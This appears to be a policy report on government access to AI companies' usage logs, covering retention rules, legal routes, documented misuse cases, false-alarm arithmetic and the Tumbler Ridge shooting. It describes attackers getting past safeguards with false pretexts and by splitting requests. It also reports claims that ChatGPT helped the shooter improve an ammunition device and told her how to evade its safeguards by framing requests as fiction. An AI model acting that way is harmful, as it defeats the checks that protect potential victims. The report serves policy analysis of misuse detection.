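# Government access to AI usage logs for detecting misuse

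## What AI companies record and how governments can obtain it

Companies that run AI models usually keep usage logs, which record users' questions and the model's answers, along with details of who asked and when. They keep these logs so that users can return to old chats and safety staff can find people who break the rules. Governments are interested in the logs because some contain evidence of people preparing cyberattacks, violence or weapons. Police and intelligence agencies can already obtain some of these records, generally by naming a suspect. Wider access would let a government search the logs for suspects it does not yet know about.

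The provider is the company that runs the model. It may have built the model, or it may resell one that another company built. The provider holds the log, so a government that wants the log has to know which company runs the model.

### A prompt typed into a chat app

Suppose someone with a personal ChatGPT account asks how to find weak points in a company's network. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stores the prompt and the answer. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI also collects the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, along with the request's IP address, date and time, the type of device, and a rough location estimated from the IP address.

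A ChatGPT conversation stays in the user's account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes it from view immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI must keep longer for security or legal reasons and chats it has already unlinked from the account. A "temporary" chat never appears in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

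To prevent misuse, OpenAI reserves the right to monitor anything users submit. It also reserves the right to share personal data with government authorities, even without a legal demand, if it determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law.

Other chat services keep similar records for different periods. By default, Google deletes a user's activity in its Gemini app after 18 months (Google, *Gemini*). Users can turn off the saving of activity, but Google (2026) still uses their chats to protect its users and the public, with some help from human reviewers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps chats until the user deletes them and then erases them within 30 days. If its automated systems flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, however, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the score the system assigned for up to seven (Anthropic,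 *How long do you store my data?*). OpenAI may also keep material from banned accounts, with no stated time limit. The records an investigator would most want therefore tend to be kept longer than the rest, but only if the company's own systems have already flagged something.

### A prompt sent through a reseller

Businesses mostly reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it prompts. Retention is shorter for API data. As of November 2026, OpenAI by default keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of API traffic for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of programs called classifiers, which score text for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives 30 days as the normal limit for API data, with the same exceptions for flagged material.

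Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) has required prompts and outputs from its most capable models to be kept for 30 days. The rule applies on every platform that offers these models, even to business customers who had previously arranged for no storage. The company argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access.

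A software firm might run its customer-service assistant on Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models under the 30-day rule. The firm buys access through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud division, AWS, resells models from many makers. When a customer types a question, the firm's server passes it to AWS, which runs the model and returns the answer. The firm can keep its own record for as long as its policies allow. AWS keeps the prompt and the answer in its own systems for up to 30 days and does not share them with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*, so Anthropic has no record of the exchange. Automated classifiers search the stored data for abuse, and AWS staff may review what they flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS may not know who typed the question, because the account and network address it sees belong to the software firm.

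InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June 2026, customers who wanted to use Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. By November, AWS had labelled that setting "legacy" and was sharing no content with model makers.

It is less clear who holds the data when customers use Claude through Google Cloud. Google Cloud tells customers that they must enable sharing of their Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic states that data retained on Google's platform stays there. Anthropic also offers a second version of Claude on Google Cloud that it manages itself. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that Anthropic processes the data for that version. An investigator with a valid order for one customer's Claude prompts would first have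 to find out which product the customer had bought.

Google's terms also changed with the newest models. For most Google models, the company logs only prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious and keeps them for up to 90 days. Authorised employees may read them, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. For outside models that Google designates as "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, it logs all customers' prompts and responses, flagged or not, for up to 30 days.

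### Zero data retention

Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after answering. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this because they have their own duties of confidentiality. Customers need the provider's approval to get it, and personal accounts are not eligible. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans.

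Anthropic's 30-day rule conflicted with these agreements, and both companies announced ways around the problem. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that keeps content in storage the customer controls. Automated checks run across related requests, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. A month later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a similar design in which flags go directly to the customer's staff. While Anthropic finishes the system, eligible AWS customers have zero data retention on the Fable models until the end of 2026.

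These designs move the log from the provider to the customer. A government that served an order on OpenAI would get an alert category at most, and would have to go to the bank or hospital for the text. But whatever the agreement, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its classifier flags them as apparent child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, even from customers with zero data retention. OpenAI can also withdraw the arrangement from a particular customer for particular models, with notice, if it needs to investigate a severe risk.

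The amount of misuse that zero data retention conceals is uncertain. A criminal with a new account and a stolen credit card is unlikely to pass the approval process, but one who steals an approved company's credentials does not need approval. Anthropic lists such thefts among the misuse it has seen.

### How chats differ from phone and search records

A phone company's call records show who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Search logs show what people looked for, typically in a few words. A chat log contains both sides of a conversation that may run for weeks, often including the user's reasons for asking. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, says these conversations sometimes contain more personal information than people would share with a search engine (Abdalla, 2026, *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*). AI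 companies may also keep what they infer about a user from past chats. For example, an assistant that remembers earlier conversations could store a note that its user is a nurse or is getting divorced.

An AI agent carries out tasks by operating other software. If it is connected to a user's email, workplace messages or browser, it may have access to private correspondence, browsing history, screenshots and passwords, and some of this can also end up in the log. When ChatGPT draws on a connected Gmail or Google Drive account during a chat, OpenAI stores that data until the user deletes the conversation, even if the user disconnects the app. The emails will often include text written by people who have never used ChatGPT.

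A government can obtain only what a company has chosen to keep, and in a form that links it to a person, as Abdalla points out. A chat log also doesn't show what happened outside the chat. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for an email requesting an overdue payment. The user might be running a scam, or might be owed money by a colleague and feel awkward about asking for it, and the text would be the same in both cases.

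### Five routes to the records

A government can come by usage logs in five ways, some of them already routine and some so far familiar only from other industries.

- A *provider report* is a disclosure that a company makes to the authorities, by choice or by law, after finding suspected misuse itself. In the first half of 2026, by the count in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for suspected child abuse material.
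- A *targeted order* is a legal demand for the records of a named person or account, such as a warrant for one suspect's chats.
- A *reverse search* is a legal demand to identify everyone who entered a given prompt or did a given thing. In a US child-safety case that Abdalla describes, an anonymous suspect told an undercover officer about some prompts they had given ChatGPT, and the government used those prompts to seek the user's identity.
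- A *bulk transfer* copies large sets of records to a government database, most of them about people under no suspicion. The US Treasury obtained payment messages in this way from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send one another payment instructions.
- A *search at the provider* is a government query run on logs that stay with the company, which releases only the matches. US banks do something close to this when the Treasury sends them a list of suspects and they check their own accounts against it.

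### Subpoenas, warrants and foreign intelligence

In American criminal cases, the government usually obtains records with a subpoena or a warrant. A subpoena is a written demand for records that a prosecutor or agency can usually issue without a judge's approval. A warrant must come from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

OpenAI's (2026) request policy requires a subpoena or court order for "non-content" data, such as a user's name, email address and payment details, and a warrant or its equivalent for prompts and outputs. The agency must identify the account unambiguously and specify a time period. These requirements suit a targeted order much better than a reverse search. OpenAI may disclose data without any legal process if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. It tells users before disclosing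 their data unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. While preparing its paperwork, an agency can ask OpenAI to suspend ordinary deletion and preserve a user's data for 90 days, which can be renewed if the agency files a valid extension.

Governments make few requests to OpenAI for user data, but the number is rising. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for non-content data and 75 for content, and it disclosed content from 84 accounts. In the following six months, it received 620 requests for non-content data and 146 for content. OpenAI's own reports on child abuse material still outnumbered these requests by more than a hundred to one.

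A criminal investigation starts from a suspected crime and may end in a trial, where the defence can challenge how the police got their evidence. Intelligence agencies gather information about foreign governments, groups and individuals, often without suspecting a crime, and the people concerned may never find out. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to request both content and non-content data for foreign intelligence, as Anthropic explains in its report on government requests, and national security letters allow it to request limited information about a user's identity. Anthropic publishes figures on these demands once a year, after a year's delay. From 2008 until it lapsed in June 2026, Section 702 of the same Act also let agencies collect foreigners' communications from US providers without individual warrants.

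### What state access would add

The large providers already scan their traffic for misuse, and Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule so that it could search for patterns across time and accounts. But each provider sees only its own customers' activity. If someone plans one part of an attack with ChatGPT and another with Claude, a government with access to both logs could connect the two parts, which neither company could do alone. The government could also compare the logs with information from other sources, such as the network addresses behind an earlier attack, and it can arrest people, whereas a company can only close their accounts.

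None of this applies to someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer, because no provider keeps a log. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and treats such local use as a gap in coverage. Fifteen of the twenty already have a technical basis in commercial products, by Ansari's count, while the law on monitoring lags behind the technology. A government could probably build a system for searching usage logs before it had settled the rules for one. It has to decide whether its own searches would find enough misuse that providers miss to justify the false alarms, the loss of privacy for users under no suspicion, and the damage to foreign customers' trust.

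## What usage logs can reveal, and how many alarms would be false

A government searching usage logs has to decide what to look for. Hackers, weapons researchers, people planning an attack and fraudsters leave different traces, and each group has innocent counterparts who type much the same things. The groups also differ greatly in size, so a search that works tolerably for fraud could be nearly useless for terrorist plots, even if the software were equally accurate for both.

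Most of the public evidence comes from reports in which AI companies describe users they have banned. The most detailed recent one, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases, so they show what a log can contain but not how common misuse is.

### Cyberattacks

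Attackers now leave much of the hands-on work to AI, so a log can hold a nearly complete record of a break-in. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and traced it to a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The company reported in November that the group had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to AI CERTs, a company that certifies AI skills.

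The attackers had told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences. The story was plausible because companies pay specialists to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A genuine tester's log would contain many of the same commands. The difference is whether the system's owner agreed to the test, and that agreement is usually recorded in a contract the AI company never sees.

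Sometimes the list of targets shows that a user is not a legitimate security tester, because no tester would have permission to attack all of them. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone makers. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. In another case, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and got inside at least 14.

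Most accounts are probably harder to judge. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out those for which it had too little detail. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), notes that 67.3% of them used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. Security researchers also write such tools to test defences.

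Investigators also have evidence from outside the chats. Google's May 2026 update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), combined data from Gemini with the company's own research and the work of Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins for clients. Google has found an attacker with a "zero-day" exploit, which uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google believes the attacker developed it with AI and planned to use it widely. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks.

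The Russian group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used that access to send malware to guests. Microsoft, which had its own evidence of the group's work, described the method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch, two months before Anthropic published its account. A government deciding whether it needs the logs should therefore ask what they would add to evidence from the victims' networks.

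### Biological, chemical and other weapons

Dangerous biology is harder to recognise, because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that would affect how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Anthropic looked further partly because the scientists, who appeared to be civilians, planned to do the work at a military research institute.

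Anthropic describes five such cases and does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. In two of them, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly for medical purposes. Some of the compounds were close to export-controlled toxins. The classifier allowed most of this work, as Anthropic intended, because it was built to keep novices away from known weapons. These researchers were professionals working on new molecules that could become either painkillers or poisons.

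Searching by institution also produces many false alarms, even for a group of users that should be among the most suspicious. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had military uses.

Scientists may not know what their own work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If one of them had used a chatbot, the log would have contained a sincere but misleading account of the project. Users who openly say they want to cause harm are easier to find, but Anthropic regards such openness as a sign that they are not very sophisticated.

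Logs can be more informative about conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write software for guiding a rocket. Within hours of what appears to have been a failed test firing, its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. In a Russian case, by contrast, a procurement manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and each request looked mundane. Only the manager's briefings to a director revealed the purpose, by openly describing a plan to get around European trade controls.

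### Planned violence

The seven kinds of harm in Anthropic's report do not include an individual's plan to kill or injure others. There is less public evidence on what logs reveal about such plans than about hacking or propaganda, and much of it concerns people who became known because they carried out an attack. For example, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of the killer in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, months before the shooting.

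A log that contains a date, a grievance against a named person and questions about a building's entrances might come from someone planning an attack or someone writing a thriller. Other users describe violent thoughts that frighten them, or ask about a relative's threats. Someone in a rage may describe an attack in detail and never take a step towards it.

Warnings are easy to find in a killer's old chats, but judging a search for such warnings also requires knowing how many other users wrote something similar and hurt nobody. Companies could estimate this by following up a random sample of flagged accounts, although they often couldn't find out what those users did next.

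### Fraud and influence operations

Scammers and propagandists mostly need ordinary writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. Millions of honest people ask for the same help with their English. Potential victims also paste in scam messages to ask whether they are real. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. A search for the wording of a common scam might therefore return more potential victims than scammers.

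In some frauds, no single chat looks suspicious. Anthropic found that a studio in China had built more than 20 dating apps whose users believed they were talking to real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented characters and sent about 2.4 million messages, reaching at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of a legitimate companionship app, so an investigator could recognise the fraud only by knowing how the studio advertised the service.

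Political campaigns are also hard to detect from logs, because the opinions they spread are often widely held. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described a group of accounts, probably in China, that wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Many Americans believe this and say so. A Kenyan operator used Claude to produce political posts in batches of 50 and used the same template to advertise shops. In both cases the deception was about who was posting, which a reader could not tell from the text alone.

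However, propagandists' logs tend to include internal reports and remarks about their work, which are much better evidence than the posts themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian operation that ran a supposed think tank in Latin America. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Iranian propagandists repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for, and a Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

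The value of finding these campaigns also varies. One French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, most of which attracted little visible interest. Russian state media already had real audiences and could reach more people with fewer articles. A government that counted every banned propagandist as an equal success would overstate what its search had achieved.

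### Whether companies or governments found the cases first

The companies usually found the activity themselves. Anthropic says it found seven of its nine influence operations through its own detection or investigations. Of the other two, one came from a tip by INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and the Kenyan case came from a tip by OpenAI. Anthropic also says it found all six of its conventional weapons cases itself, and that its classifier picked up the first sign of the chikungunya research. It had also spotted the 2025 espionage campaign on its own systems.

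Anthropic does not say that a government tip prompted any of the influence or weapons cases. Officials may still play a larger part than the reports suggest, because Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists unnamed "intelligence partners" among the company's usual sources of leads, alongside detection tools, its enforcement team and public information.

Information more often flows from companies to governments. Anthropic passed findings to the authorities in several cases, and OpenAI did so for both operations in its October report. This record weakens the argument that governments need general access because companies are not looking. Companies may still miss a great deal, since undetected cases don't appear in any report. A government could test this by giving providers a set of past cases it knows about from other sources and asking how many they had caught.

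### What the logs miss

When people run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers, providers have no log of what they do. These models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones, but Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a smaller model can make up some of the difference by spending more computing power on each question. They expect some malicious users to turn to open-weight models for this reason. One Chinese researcher who used Claude to plan attacks on air defences already had a second model running on an internal network, so a log would contain only Claude's part of that work.

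Other users divide their activity between companies. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly finding malicious users who appeared to rely on several models. The dating-app studio, for example, used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and short replies. De Mello Barreto notes in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (2025) that a banned user can also move to a competitor.

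Even when a provider has the full conversation, it may misidentify the user. Criminals steal the keys that businesses use to reach a model through an API, and the log then attributes the criminals' requests to the business. Anthropic describes attackers who used one victim's key for about three weeks. Unauthorised resellers create a similar problem by sending many people's requests through one account. One account used to produce a grant application on poxviruses turned out to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers.

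The person behind a prompt may not know which model answered it. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude over ten days from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. An American provider's logs can therefore contain sensitive text from people who never chose an American provider. One person can also use many accounts. The Bangladeshi operator who made fake news spread the work over 29 Claude accounts, so investigators cannot assume that one account is one person.

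Logs contain even less when a service has a zero data retention agreement. The researchers behind the chikungunya application normally used a platform that reached Claude through such a service, so Anthropic had no stored text for most of what they did. It learned about the platform partly because the developers also used Claude through other accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator returned within days.

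### The value of combining logs

De Mello Barreto argues that these gaps call for a central reporting system, so that one developer can warn the others about a dangerous user. The Kenyan case supports this. OpenAI saw a banned operator return to ChatGPT and told Anthropic, which then found related activity on Claude. This did not require a government to hold either company's logs, and the companies needed to exchange only a few details about a user one of them already suspected.

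Combined logs would matter more when someone splits a plan between two companies' models and neither company sees enough to be suspicious. To connect the parts, a government would have to link accounts that may have different names, email addresses and network addresses. It would have to do this for every user, because it would not know in advance whose questions belonged together. No one knows how many plots could be found only this way, and the reports so far contain more cases in which a tip between companies was enough than cases that needed combined logs.

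### Why a good detector still produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a government searches everyone's logs for people planning a mass attack. The results depend on three numbers. The detection rate, *s*, is the share of plotters the search flags. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of innocent users it flags. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all users who are plotters.

If there are *N* users, then *N* × *b* of them are plotters, and the search correctly flags *s* × *N* × *b*. The other *N* × (1 − *b*) users are innocent, and it wrongly flags *f* × *N* × (1 − *b*). Precision is the share of flagged users who really are plotters, so it equals the correct flags divided by all flags. *N* appears in every term and cancels out:

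precision = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

If 200 of 1 billion users were plotters, a search that flagged 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 180 plotters and about 1,000,000 innocent people. Roughly one in every 5,600 flagged users would be a plotter, a precision of 0.018%.

A second review could remove most of the false alarms. If it kept the flags on 90% of the plotters and 1% of the innocent users, 162 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people would remain. One in 63 of those still flagged would be a plotter. At ten minutes a case, reviewing the first million flags would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 90 people. The two stages together would miss 38 of the 200 plotters, plus any who do not appear in the logs.

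The result is very different if the crime is more common. Suppose, again for illustration, that 100,000 of the billion users are running scams and both stages are as accurate as before.

| | Search for 200 plotters | Search for 100,000 scammers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged at first | 180 | 90,000 |
| Wrongly flagged at first | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Precision at first | 0.018% | 8.3% |
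| Correctly flagged after second review | 162 | 81,000 |
| Wrongly flagged after second review | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Precision after second review | 1.6% | 89% |

The same tools would therefore produce a fairly reliable list of scammers and a very unreliable list of plotters. Whether 1.6% is good enough depends on what happens to the people on the list. It might justify having an analyst read a few more messages to prevent a mass killing, but not 10,000 police raids. For half of the flagged users to be plotters after a single search, *f* would have to be about one in 5.6 million.

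The share of false alarms depends as much on the assumption of 200 plotters as on the accuracy of the software, and nobody knows the true number. If it were 20, a twice-reviewed list would contain about 16 plotters and the same 10,000 innocent people. A government proposing a scheme should state its estimate for each kind of misuse and compare it with the results of a trial.

### How accurate are today's classifiers?

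Few companies publish error rates for their misuse classifiers, and the available figures mostly concern weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested a system that blocks help with weapons of mass destruction, especially chemical ones. It stopped more than 95% of a set of artificial attempts to get past the model's safeguards, and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

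The published rates count pieces of traffic, while the example counts people, so the newer rate of 0.05% can't be compared directly with the example's 0.1%. One person can have hundreds of exchanges with a model. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, someone with 100 exchanges would have about a 5% chance of triggering at least one. Among a billion such users, almost 49 million would do so.

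In practice, the errors would cluster among certain users. A virologist might trigger the classifier every day and a poet might never do so, which would reduce the number of people wrongly flagged but concentrate suspicion on scientists. Requiring several alarms before flagging anyone would protect people who asked one odd question, but would do little to protect the virologist.

The false-alarm rate of a classifier that blocks answers is also a poor guide to the rate for one that reports people. A user whose question about vaccines is wrongly blocked loses an answer and can complain, so a company may accept quite a few such errors to stop one dangerous reply. If the classifier instead sent names to the police, its threshold ought to be higher, and it would then miss more of the people it was meant to find.

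The 90% detection rate in the example may also be too high. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten overtly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the work came in smaller parts. Refusing requests differs from searching logs, but both are likely to work best on people who state their intentions. The search would miss the most capable plotters more often than others.

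### AI reviewers

AI could do much of the reviewing. If a model could assess a case for ten cents, a million cases would cost $100,000. People spending ten minutes on each case would need about 167,000 hours, which would cost more than $8 million at $50 an hour. These prices are illustrative, but the gap is so large that staff time would no longer keep a government from searching widely. An AI reviewer could also read a user's whole history, which a person with ten minutes could only skim. That could help considerably in cases like the Russian procurement one, in which one frank briefing explained dozens of dull requests.

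A second review would not remove errors that come from missing facts. A novelist's plot can look like a real one to both the first classifier and the reviewer, because both work from the same text and neither can check what the user is doing offline. The example assumes that the second review clears 99% of innocent users, but the true figure will be lower if the second stage tends to repeat the first stage's mistakes. At 90%, about 100,000 innocent people would remain on the list, or more than 600 for each plotter.

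Officials could measure the reviewer's accuracy before relying on it. They could give the reviewer a random sample of flagged accounts, have trained people investigate the same accounts separately, and compare the conclusions. To find misuse that the software missed, they would also need to check some of the accounts it had cleared.

### Searching with what the government already knows

A government may already hold selectors, such as email addresses, network addresses or account names from an earlier attack. A search that starts from these examines far fewer people, and a larger share of them are likely to be guilty. Suppose a list of addresses matches 2,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers. The base rate is then 5%, compared with 0.00002% among the billion users in the plotter example. The same classifier, with *s* at 90% and *f* at 0.1%, would flag 90 attackers and about two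 innocent users, for a precision of almost 98%.

Anthropic publishes addresses and domains from its own cases so that others can look for them. A government could supply similar lists to providers, which may not know what servers an attacker has used elsewhere. Existing methods can match two lists without revealing either in full.

A match is still only a lead, because thousands of people may share a network address at a university or through a VPN, a service that hides where its users are. If an attacker used a stolen key, the match will lead first to the company that lost it. A list of known addresses also will not find a person who has never come to the government's attention. To find that person, the government would have to go back to searching by content, which has much lower precision when the crime is rare.

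## Having companies report dangerous users

A government can leave the search for dangerous users to the AI company and see only the cases the company reports. This keeps most users' chats private from the government. The arrangement works only if the company notices the dangerous user, judges the danger correctly and tells someone who can act. In the best-documented case so far, OpenAI banned a user but decided not to call the police, and she killed eight people eight months after the ban.

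### From a flagged chat to the police

A case usually begins when a classifier flags an account. An employee then reads the conversation and decides whether the user has broken the company's rules. A violation is enough to close the account, but calling the police is a separate decision with a higher threshold. OpenAI's stated policy in April 2026 was to notify law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

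If a case meets the threshold, the company sends the user's details and the relevant messages to the police, who then have to identify the person, check what they already know and decide how urgent the case is. They might visit the person's home, ask a judge for a warrant or file the report without acting on it. An account may show only an email address and a rough location, so a company in San Francisco may not know which police force to call.

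In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents. An emergency exception allows, but does not require, a provider to give a user's messages to the government if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the disclosure cannot wait. As de Mello Barreto writes, AI companies have legal ways to share threats with the authorities but no clear obligation to do so.

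The Act defines a "governmental entity" as an American one, so the emergency exception does not clearly cover a report to a foreign police force. A company might instead rely on another exception, for user consent. Companies usually claim that users consented by accepting a privacy policy, though de Mello Barreto notes that the legal force of such consent is often in question.

Courts have also not settled whether the Act covers chatbots. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had failed to show that it applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The finding is narrow because the dispute was about sealing court records. If other courts held that the Act does not apply, AI companies could volunteer a user's chats to the police without an emergency, and users' privacy would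 depend mainly on the companies' own promises.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to a young woman in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the later lawsuits. Staff reviewed the account and OpenAI banned it. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that OpenAI had not contacted the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

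The plaintiffs describe that decision differently. They allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought the user posed a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Some plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. No court has tested either version.

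The user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public.

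The magazine *Mother Jones* has since reported some of what she discussed with ChatGPT, relying partly on unnamed sources. According to The Canadian Press's summary of that report, the chatbot praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and later advised her on improving it. ChatGPT also reportedly told her that she could get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If so, it showed her how to write prompts that a reviewer would find hard to tell from a novelist's.

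### OpenAI's new threshold

O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February, described a looser test for calling the police. OpenAI had recognised that a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a means and a time in the chat. It had made its criteria more flexible and brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

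The new test would have caught this user, but OpenAI wrote the letter knowing what she had done. A looser test also leads to referrals of more people who will never hurt anyone. OpenAI could count the additional referrals by applying the old and new tests to a sample of past bans.

It is unclear when the looser test took effect. O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the exact date. OpenAI may have adopted the new test before the shooting, while it still had a record of the banned account. If so, rechecking old bans against the new test might have led to a referral in time. In the letter, O'Leary promised periodic reviews of the thresholds used by OpenAI's automated systems but did not mention reviewing users already banned.

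British Columbia asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). A police visit in June 2025 might have led officers to remove guns or find the user treatment, or it might have changed nothing. OpenAI argues that much of the evidence about causes is in the province, as are the police officers, mental health providers and school officials who could testify (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). That evidence should help show how much a call would have helped the police.

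### The lawsuits

The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived the Tumbler Ridge shooting with catastrophic injuries, first sued OpenAI in British Columbia, according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. In April 2026, seven families sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. Thirty people who were at the school, including students and teachers, filed suits on 2 September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that the province's premier blamed OpenAI for the new cases, saying the company had walked away from mediation.

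British Columbia and the local school board filed their own suit on 21 September. They want OpenAI to cover costs including policing, health care, and demolishing and replacing the school, but they name no figure. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that their eight claims match the first eight, in the same order, in an earlier suit by the family of the murdered educational assistant.

The main claim rests on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. No court has applied that duty to an AI company. The educational assistant's husband, Mark Stacey, argues that it should extend to OpenAI because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Therapists also know their patients and usually see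 only a few dozen, whereas OpenAI would have this duty for hundreds of millions of users it has never met.

On 18 November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment's free speech protections cover conversations with chatbots as they cover books and video games. No reported ruling has yet decided either point. The judge ordered most of the chat logs released on 8 December. The release will exclude conversations about making weapons and explosives while the parties work out how to file them under seal.

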